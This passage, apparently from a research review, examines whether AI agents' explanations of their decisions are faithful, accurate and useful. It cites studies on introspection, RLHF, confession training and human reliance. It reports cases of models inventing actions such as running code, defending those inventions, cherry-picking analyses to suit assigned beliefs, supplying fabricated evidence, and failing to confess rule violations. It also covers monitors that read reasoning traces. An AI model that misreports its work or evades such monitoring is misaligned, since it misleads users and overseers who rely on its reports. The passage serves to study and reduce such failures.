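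Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, and the rate was about 7% for the strongest models. This measure doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so it probably includes some cases they would have got wrong anyway.

GPT-5.2 gave a highly misleading explanation when it had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. An observer who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved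 similarly on the same question.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help more than any sensible explanation would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had reached the same decision. The original explanations were consistently more informative, even when the outside model was stronger, but the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. For the other families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points. An outside explanation therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, which also matters when an assistant explains another agent's choice.

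Part of the benefit may also have little to do with the particular reasons an explanation gives. Without explanations, the observers tended to predict too many changes. For instance, when a model's decision had stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as explanations correcting a bias. But an explanation might also make the original decision look more settled, whatever reasons it gives.

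Simulatability can't distinguish two causes that always occur together. If a travel site lists the cheapest flights first, the explanation "I chose the cheapest" will correctly predict every proposal of an agent that takes the first result. The difference would show only when the cheapest flight isn't first. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which cases the experimenter picks.

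The mean gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions substantially worse. None of the models had a clear incentive to conceal its reasons, so the results may not apply to an agent that earns commission.

### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. They mainly criticise tests that change the input, which assume that a model behaves consistently, treats similar inputs similarly and relies on the input for its answer. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when someone removes a comma, or answer from what it learned in training even after the relevant words are removed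 from the input.

Experimenters can deal with random variation by repeating the test, as Matton and colleagues did, or by measuring its effect. Mayne and colleagues calculated that random variation would limit the gain to 78% even for an imaginary observer who always knew the most likely answer of the model Qwen3-32B. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for the flight test. A proposal that changes when the flights are reordered might also have changed after any trivial edit. The test therefore needs a control, such as rewording the request without changing its meaning. The order has a special influence only if reordering the flights changes the proposal more often than rewording does.

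When a model ignores the input, the test may be working as intended. If the agent says it chose A for its price but proposes A just as often when no prices are available, the rationale is probably unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this interpretation. Their more persuasive point is that unnatural edits can cause unusual behaviour, such as a refusal to answer, which is a good reason to use real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote because they consider it based on faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't address the strongest evidence that these explanations are informative.

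They also object that asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. This matters if we want to know how the model behaves when nobody asks for reasons. It matters less for an agent that always gives a rationale with its proposal, because the experimenter can test it under the same conditions in which it is used.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. If so, it would have to guess its reasons like an outside observer, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people did.

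### Reports of internal states

Agents also describe their own condition, for example by telling the user "I'm confident about this flight". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports stay the same when only the surrounding language changes. He asked four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. Each time a model used a tool, it had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

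In one condition, the models could also use a tool described as clearing their internal caches and returning them to a neutral state. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. In the control condition, the extra tool was described only as checking the system's status, and ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57 points, depending on the model. Ratings fell more with the reset tool for all four models, but the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1.

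Szeider then told the models to base their ratings only on their progress and to ignore any language about strain. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the reset tool. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The models may have written whatever suited the tool's description. Szeider points out that the description may instead have changed the models' internal processing, much as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels, and the ratings may have reflected that change accurately. His experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but in both cases the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. The study doesn't test the reasons models give for decisions, but Szeider recommends similar checks for reports of confidence. For the travel agent, an experimenter could add a useless tool that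 returns "calibration complete" and see whether the agent reports more confidence about the flight.

### What evidence on introspection adds

Introspection would give a model a way to explain its decisions without guessing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's report about itself as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred it from its own output. The model must also represent the state to itself before putting it into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

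To test for such awareness, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text, which left a pattern representing "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were no false alarms in 100 control trials. But the same paper warns that models can't reliably distinguish interference with their internal activity from manipulation of their input, so they may only be noticing that something is unusual.

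Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended a choice they hadn't made. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checked its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant to write the word, and that changing that state could mislead it.

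Other studies test whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It describes a model that predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. A model can also sometimes report its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its output is, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that these reports follow the style of the text the model has just written, and that a different model can infer the temperature from the same text equally well.

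*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the experiment closest to choosing a flight. Researchers gave imaginary decision-makers random preferences, expressed as weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes. They trained models on 5,000 choices that followed from these weights, without showing them the weights. The trained models could report the weights, while models without this training could not guess them. The trained models made their reports in a separate conversation, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices. This shows that a model can learn to report what its decisions depend on. But training may have taught the model a general statement about itself, such as "I care a lot about price", which it recalls without observing how it makes a particular decision. That statement would be wrong whenever something else, such as the order of the list, determined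 the choice.

Training a model to describe itself can produce this kind of disconnected report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that after ordinary training on correct answers, models learned to give reports that bypassed the internal signal they were supposed to describe. Changing the signal during training reduced the problem, since a model then had to use the signal to report it correctly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a decision and the model's report about it share the same internal computation. Such a test could distinguish a report that depends on the decision process from one that happens to match it, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial agent don't normally have.

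## Accurate reports of what the agent did, and what training does to them

Besides reasons, a rationale usually contains claims about what the agent did. "I compared twelve flights and chose the cheapest one that lands before your meeting" implies that the agent found twelve flights, looked at their arrival times and compared their prices. Someone can check most of this against the action log, without running the agent again or looking inside the model.

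### Checking a report against the log

A flight search happens outside the model, so it leaves an entry in the log. If the log shows a single search that returned two flights, the agent did not compare twelve, and one run is enough to establish this. But the log doesn't record the agent's reasons. If the agent had seen both prices before it proposed Option A, price could have been its reason, but so could the order of the list. At most, a log can rule a reason out. For example, if the agent looked up the chance of missing the meeting only after it had proposed Option B, what it found can't have been its reason for the proposal.

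Some claims about actions are also hard to check. If the agent claims to have read the airline's refund policy, the log can show that a tool delivered the page to the model, but not that the model took account of the relevant clause. A comparison the model makes in its own text, without a tool call, leaves no entry in the log. If the agent can edit the log, the log is no more reliable than the rationale.

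Reports of actions can fail in four ways:

| Failure | The agent tells the user | The log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented action | "I compared twelve flights" | One search, which returned two flights |
| Omitted attempt | "These are the two best options" | An earlier search that also found a suitable train |
| Unstated assumption | "A is £80 cheaper" | A search for fares without checked luggage |
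| Overstated certainty | "The risk of missing the meeting is 12%" | One web page with last year's delays |

An invented action is the easiest to detect because the log has no entry for it. An omission is harder to detect because every sentence in the report may be true, so the reader has to search the log for things the report doesn't mention. Assumptions often appear only in the settings of a search, and some appear nowhere because the agent accepted a default. To detect overstated certainty, the reader has to judge how much confidence the evidence in the log justifies.

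The best-known cases of invented actions come from a study that the research organisation Transluce published in April 2025. It tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop outside the chat. When users challenged these claims, it often defended them with further inventions. Transluce suggested that this might happen partly because the model could no longer see its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had reached an answer, it would then have no record of how it did so, and would produce a plausible story instead of saying so.

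OpenAI tested for similar behaviour before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. It asked models about images it had removed from the question. The released o3 confidently described the missing images about 87% of the time, and GPT-5 about 9%. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a monitor that read the models' reasoning traces flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The monitor could detect only deception that was visible in the trace, so the true rates may be higher.

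Unstated assumptions can matter even when nobody intends to mislead. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two agents to reproduce 72 numerical results from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, the agents matched every result except one that was misprinted in the article. Given only a description of the methods, they almost never matched a result exactly, though they got its direction and statistical significance right 69% to 78% of the time. Much of the difference came from choices the article didn't mention, such as how to treat people who didn't report their income.

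### Reporting only the analyses that suit

An agent that tries many approaches and reports only one can mislead its reader without making a false statement. Researchers have studied this most closely in data analysis, where most questions can be analyzed in more than one way. To test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, for example, an analyst has to decide how to measure both, which countries to include and what else to adjust for, and different choices can reverse the answer.

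Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents this question along with survey data that 42 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph giving it a belief for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of its 100 results to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief, and repeated the experiment with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

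On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results. On immigration, the "pro" agents tended to find that immigration increased support for welfare, and the "anti" agents tended to find that it reduced support. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes to welfare. The two groups' estimates still differed by 0.008.

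The software had recorded every model, so Miao and colleagues could see where the disagreement arose. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine as each group tried more of the methods that favoured its belief. For example, the "pro" agents were more likely to measure immigration by the number of new arrivals, which tended to produce positive estimates, and less likely to use the total number of immigrants, which tended to produce negative ones. When an early model showed a negative effect, an "anti" agent noted it as a consistent finding, while a "pro" agent attributed essentially the same result to differences between countries and planned further adjustments. The agents' choice of which result to report widened the gap further, because the reported result favoured their belief more than their average result in the last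 round did.

Reading the reports would not have revealed much of this. Another AI system reviewed a summary of each of the 160 reported analyses and found no major error in 137, and the gaps above come only from those 137. Three human experts checked each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The experts often disagreed, so passing the review is a fairly loose standard. But neither belief produced noticeably worse analyses than the other, and the problem was that each report left out 99 results.

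Miao and colleagues propose a number, the *m-value*, for how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. To estimate it, they have agents with varied beliefs run thousands of analyses, and keep those that pass review. They then find the share of results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, and double the smaller share:

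m = 2 × min(share at or below, share at or above)

Suppose 1,000 analyses pass review and only 15 give a result at least as negative as the reported one. The m-value is then 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. If researchers picked their analyses at random from those available, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% had one that low. The comparison analyses cost about $100 to produce. A low m-value means that most other reasonable methods would have given a less extreme answer. It doesn't show that the result is wrong, since the best method may be one that few agents try, and the value depends on which agents supplied the comparison.

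### When the conclusion moves and the estimates don't

Alizadeh and colleagues used much the same data and question, but found that a stated belief had little effect. They ran Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, 20 times each with each version of the instructions. When the instructions described the agent as someone who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, both agents' average estimate changed only from −0.008 to −0.007. The number of runs that ended in support of this hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be due to chance.

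Differences in method may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. They also looked at the single result each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate a run produced, which would hide a biased final choice. But a biased choice should still have affected the agents' written conclusions in the Alizadeh study, and those hardly changed. The models and procedures also differed, so we can't tell how strongly a stated belief would affect an agent in ordinary use.

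Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents more directly to explore defensible alternative approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. In 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Yet its estimates were much the same as before. On average, 26.0% of the estimates in a run were negative and statistically significant, compared with 18.7% under the neutral instructions, a difference small enough to be chance. Codex's supportive conclusions rose only from 3 to 5.

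The new instructions changed how Claude Code got from its estimates to a conclusion. Under the neutral instructions, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had written before seeing the results, such as requiring at least four of six effects to be negative and significant. Under the new instructions, only 2 of 20 did. Most runs wrote no rule in advance, and nearly all of those then found support. One run adopted a new rule after seeing the results, deciding that 16 of 18 effects pointing in the expected direction was enough. A reader who compared only the numbers would have found almost nothing amiss, even though the reports' conclusions were the opposite of what most runs concluded under the neutral instructions.

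In the flight example, the user or their assistant can therefore set a rule before the agent searches, such as "the cheapest flight with less than a 5% chance of missing the meeting". Any departure from the rule is then visible in the proposal.

### Beliefs that nobody assigned

An agent can also bring its own beliefs to a task. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical numbers under different labels, in 1,800 runs across three subject areas. In the medical task, the agents received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or X. Separate questions had already shown that all four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

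The data contained a real harmful effect. An agent could find it by adjusting for differences between people that existed before the exposure. If the agent also adjusted for later events, such as follow-up visits, the estimated effect shrank or disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis that included these later variables in 6% of runs when the exposure was labelled alcohol and in 66% when it was labelled the vaccine. After first fitting the correct model, it ran on average about one more command in the alcohol version and between four and five more in the vaccine version. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed analysis under either label.

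Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for thinking a vaccine is safe should want stronger evidence before accepting that it causes cancer. To distinguish this from bending the analysis to fit a belief, Yang made a second set of records in which the exposure did nothing and adjusting for the later variables made it falsely appear harmful. If an agent had adjusted for follow-up visits only because it thought they mattered more for vaccines, it should have done so more often in the vaccine version again. Instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 preferred the flawed analysis only for alcohol, in 12% and 20% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 never preferred it, so the evidence that it bends its methods in both directions is weaker. Yang calls the overall evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

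Clearer instructions helped only partly. GLM-5.2 found the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs with the original task. This rose to 28% when the task specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when the instructions also stated that the later variables came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 found alcohol harmful in every run.

These beliefs are harder for a user to allow for than an instruction, because they don't appear in the request and usually don't appear in the report either. An AI travel agent might believe that budget airlines are unreliable, and keep looking for delay statistics until it finds some that rule out the cheaper flight. The log would show the extra searches, but the user could recognise them as biased only if they knew that the agent searches less when the first result supports its belief.

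### Training on approval

Developers shape both how models do their work and how they report it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, training rewards both equally.

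Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' work, allowing 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program. People approved more of the models' work after the training, but it was barely more often correct. The share of wrong work that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for answers about the stories (from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models) and by about 18 points for programs. The model trained to answer questions supported its wrong answers with evidence that it invented or picked selectively from the stories.

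But the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reward model was never given the stories, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. The model answering the questions was given such a short extract that it couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. They repeated one version of the story task with a newer model, gave both that model and the reward model the full stories, and made some other changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

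Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect to the missing text, but when they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned very little and didn't get worse as its reward rose. The choice of model or another of their changes must therefore have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and mention that training on users' feedback has had this effect in real products, but they dispute that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the effect is in normal training.

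Even so, agents could easily meet a situation like the flawed version, because a reward model that isn't shown the story is much like a user who approves a flight without seeing the search results. If a company trained its travel-booking agent on how often users accept its proposals, and users accepted nearly all of them without checking, the agent would gain little by searching properly but could gain something by sounding thorough.

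### Rewarding an honest account separately

One remedy is to stop using the same reward for the work and for the report on it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained in this way. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model does the task, and its answer receives the usual reward.
2. A further instruction asks for a confession. The model must list everything the answer was supposed to achieve, assess whether it did so, and note any uncertainties or judgement calls.
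3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to confess. Admitting to a shortcut never reduces the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making sure the counts were right. In its confession, it said that it had added the labels and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

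*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way for a model to earn the reward for its confession, even when it cheated on the task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to earn the task reward. When it then has to confess, it might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a denial. But if it can show exactly how it fooled the tests, the judge can verify this easily, perhaps 90% of the time, so admitting it is more likely to be rewarded than denying it.

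OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both rewards on tasks like the letter. The model learned to write answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it reported nearly every failure.

Across OpenAI's tests, which it designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. If it had broken its instructions in 22% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five. Most missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. A confession is therefore least helpful when the agent has misread a search result and believes what it is reporting.

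Confessions require a second output and extra training, and they reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and still omit something nobody thought to ask about. They also found that a monitor that read confessions was often worse than one that read reasoning traces at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. This fits the distinction between actions and reasons, since a model can more easily report that it broke a rule than identify what influenced it.

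Confessions might help with selective reporting because they require the agent to report its judgement calls, which could include analyses it tried and dropped. OpenAI's posts don't report a test of this. Simpler methods may also improve honesty. In 2025, Anthropic compared several techniques on models made to state falsehoods. The best were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty.

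### Training for solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another remedy is to reward work that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong prover model and a weaker verifier model on school mathematics problems. The prover had to write convincing solutions, some correct and some wrong, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As the two models improved in turn, the correct solutions had to become clear enough for the verifier to recognise. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people also found the resulting text easier to evaluate.

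The prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that the verifier can follow it, without changing the answer. Kim and Lee want the verifier to accept every rewritten solution whose answer is correct (*completeness*) and to reject every argument for a wrong answer (*soundness*).

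On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions got 56.9%, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. A single model trained in the older way got only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. They used small, older models and did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily. They report only that the solutions became shorter and more structured.

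Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" if its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. This differs from the faithfulness of a rationale, because the translator can replace a confused route to the right answer with a neat one that the solver never took. Its text then justifies the answer in a way that a checker can test, but doesn't explain how the solver found it. A justification may be all the user needs for a mathematics problem. For a flight, a clear argument that A is the cheapest of the options found would still be useful, but it wouldn't explain why the agent had searched for only two.

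This kind of training also needs problems with known answers, so a developer could use it for questions such as which of twelve fares is lowest, but not for whether £80 is worth a later start.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training is meant to remove an unwanted influence instead of making the model report it. In one version, described in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions without any misleading cue and saved its reasoning and answers. They then added a cue, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and trained the model to give the saved responses anyway. This method doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answers. Training on one type of cue reduced the biased reasoning it caused by 86% on new tasks, and reduced biased reasoning caused by other types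 of cue by an average of 37%.

A developer could apply this to the travel agent by training it to make the same proposal whatever order the flights are in. The order would then no longer affect the proposal, so the rationale wouldn't need to mention it. But the developer has to know which influences are unwanted. In Yang's medical task, for instance, people could disagree about how far the word "vaccine" should affect a conclusion. The training also makes the model repeat its original response more reliably, even if that response was wrong or gave false reasons.

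### What developers now ask of their models

Two companies have written down how their models should explain their own conduct. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current form in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. One of its standards is that Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. Claude may decline to give its reasons but may not lie about them. If it does only part of a task, it must not pass the result off as its best work. Claude can explore ideas in its reasoning traces, but they should reflect the true reasoning behind what it then does.

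By default, the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models to mislead users, whether by stating something false or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Models should be open about their actions, especially any that a user might find surprising. If an agent has departed from an agreed plan or used a tool with unintended effects, it should admit this without being asked.

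These documents describe the companies' aims, not what their models reliably do. The rules about reporting actions are easier to enforce than those about reporting reasons, because a developer can check a report of actions against a log and reward or penalise the model accordingly. A model can report its true reasoning only as far as it has access to that reasoning, and the evidence that models have such access is mixed.

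The rules are also harder to apply when one person gives the instructions and another reads the result. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select supportive results, they knew how it had reached its conclusion. Anyone else who read "the hypothesis is supported" would not know unless the report mentioned the instruction. Similarly, if a company tells its AI travel agent which flights to favour, the user won't know unless the agent discloses it.

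## Usefulness: whether explanations help people accept the right proposals

A user may approve the wrong flight even after reading a rationale that gives the agent's real reasons and reports its work accurately. To find out whether explanations help, researchers give people decisions that have a right answer and record which proposals they accept. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines *appropriate reliance* as accepting a correct proposal or correcting a wrong one, *overreliance* as failing to correct a wrong proposal, and *underreliance* as failing to accept a correct one.

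These terms describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, someone in a hurry may accept a flight proposed by an agent they don't much trust.

The choice of flight has a right answer if the user has set a rule for it. If they want the cheapest flight with less than a 5% chance of missing the meeting, Option B is right and Option A, with its 12% risk, is wrong. Without such a rule, the choice may be a judgement call, which needs a different standard.

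### Why more acceptance isn't enough

Suppose 80% of an agent's proposals are right. If we count a decision as good when the user accepts a right proposal or rejects a wrong one, then

joint accuracy = 0.8 × (share of right proposals accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong proposals rejected)

A user who accepts everything scores 80%, the same as the agent alone. Here are three other users:

| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Joint accuracy |
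|---|---|---|---|
| Reads no explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.56 + 0.12 = 68% |
| Reads a persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% | 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% |
| Reads an informative explanation | 90% | 40% | 0.72 + 0.12 = 84% |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by six points, even though its reader no longer distinguishes right proposals from wrong ones. The gain comes entirely from accepting more proposals from an agent that is usually right, and accepting every proposal would have raised accuracy further. A good explanation therefore has to help users make this distinction. Higher acceptance doesn't show that it does, and neither does higher accuracy unless we also know how accurate the agent would have been alone.

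A user improves on the agent only by rejecting more wrong proposals than right ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, right proposals are four times as common as wrong ones, so a user who rejects 10% of the right proposals must reject more than 40% of the wrong ones. If the agent is right 95% of the time, right proposals are 19 times as common, so a user who rejects 5% of the right proposals must reject more than 95% of the wrong ones.

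The formula simplifies in two ways. It counts every rejection of a wrong flight as a success, even though the user still has to find a better one. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although missing the meeting may matter far more than spending £80 unnecessarily.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier experiments in favour of explanations, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone managed 87.0%. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also warns that explanations in such studies may simply have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly.

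Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and the AI judged 84% of them correctly. In the third task, participants answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. The studies involved 1,626 people, with around 100 in each version of each task. Participants earned more for correct answers, and those judging reviews could win an extra bonus only by beating the AI's score.

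Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some people also saw an explanation of that answer, and others saw explanations of the two likeliest answers. A third group saw the second answer explained only when the AI was unsure. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, and short arguments written by one of the researchers for the logic questions.

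On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding an explanation of any type, even one written by a researcher, didn't significantly improve people's scores on any task.

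This average combines opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could have caught those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the AI less.

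*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed these results. Participants relied on the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but their decisions were only slightly worse for it. The re-analysis suggests that explanations should help people tell which answers are likely to be wrong, rather than lower their reliance overall. A general warning such as "I am sometimes wrong about flights" would therefore achieve little, because it doesn't identify the answers to doubt.

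Bansal and colleagues randomly assigned people to the different versions, so their experiment is good evidence about these explanations. But participants spent only about 17 seconds on each review, and the explanations were highlighted words, which are very different from the arguments a language model can write.

### Evidence from many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments on a common scale. The scale is *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

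Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. People identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to doubt the AI. If so, users who delegate a decision because they are poor at it will also be worse at judging whether to accept the AI's proposal.

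*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same researchers' earlier work for generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI help performed 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

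This is weak evidence that explanations help people tell right proposals from wrong ones. As with the persuasive explanation above, people can gain by deferring more to an AI that is better than they are, and the paper reports the link only for gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

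Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason why explanations often fail to help. In most experiments, participants never find out whether their decisions were right, so they can't learn which explanations to believe. Berger and colleagues found such feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When people had explanations without feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

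None of these studies varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they outperformed the AI with or without explanations. Feedback is also harder to get outside the laboratory. A traveller who takes Option B will never know whether Option A would have got them to the meeting on time, and someone who replaces a cancelled flight once a year has few chances to learn.

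### Explanations from language models

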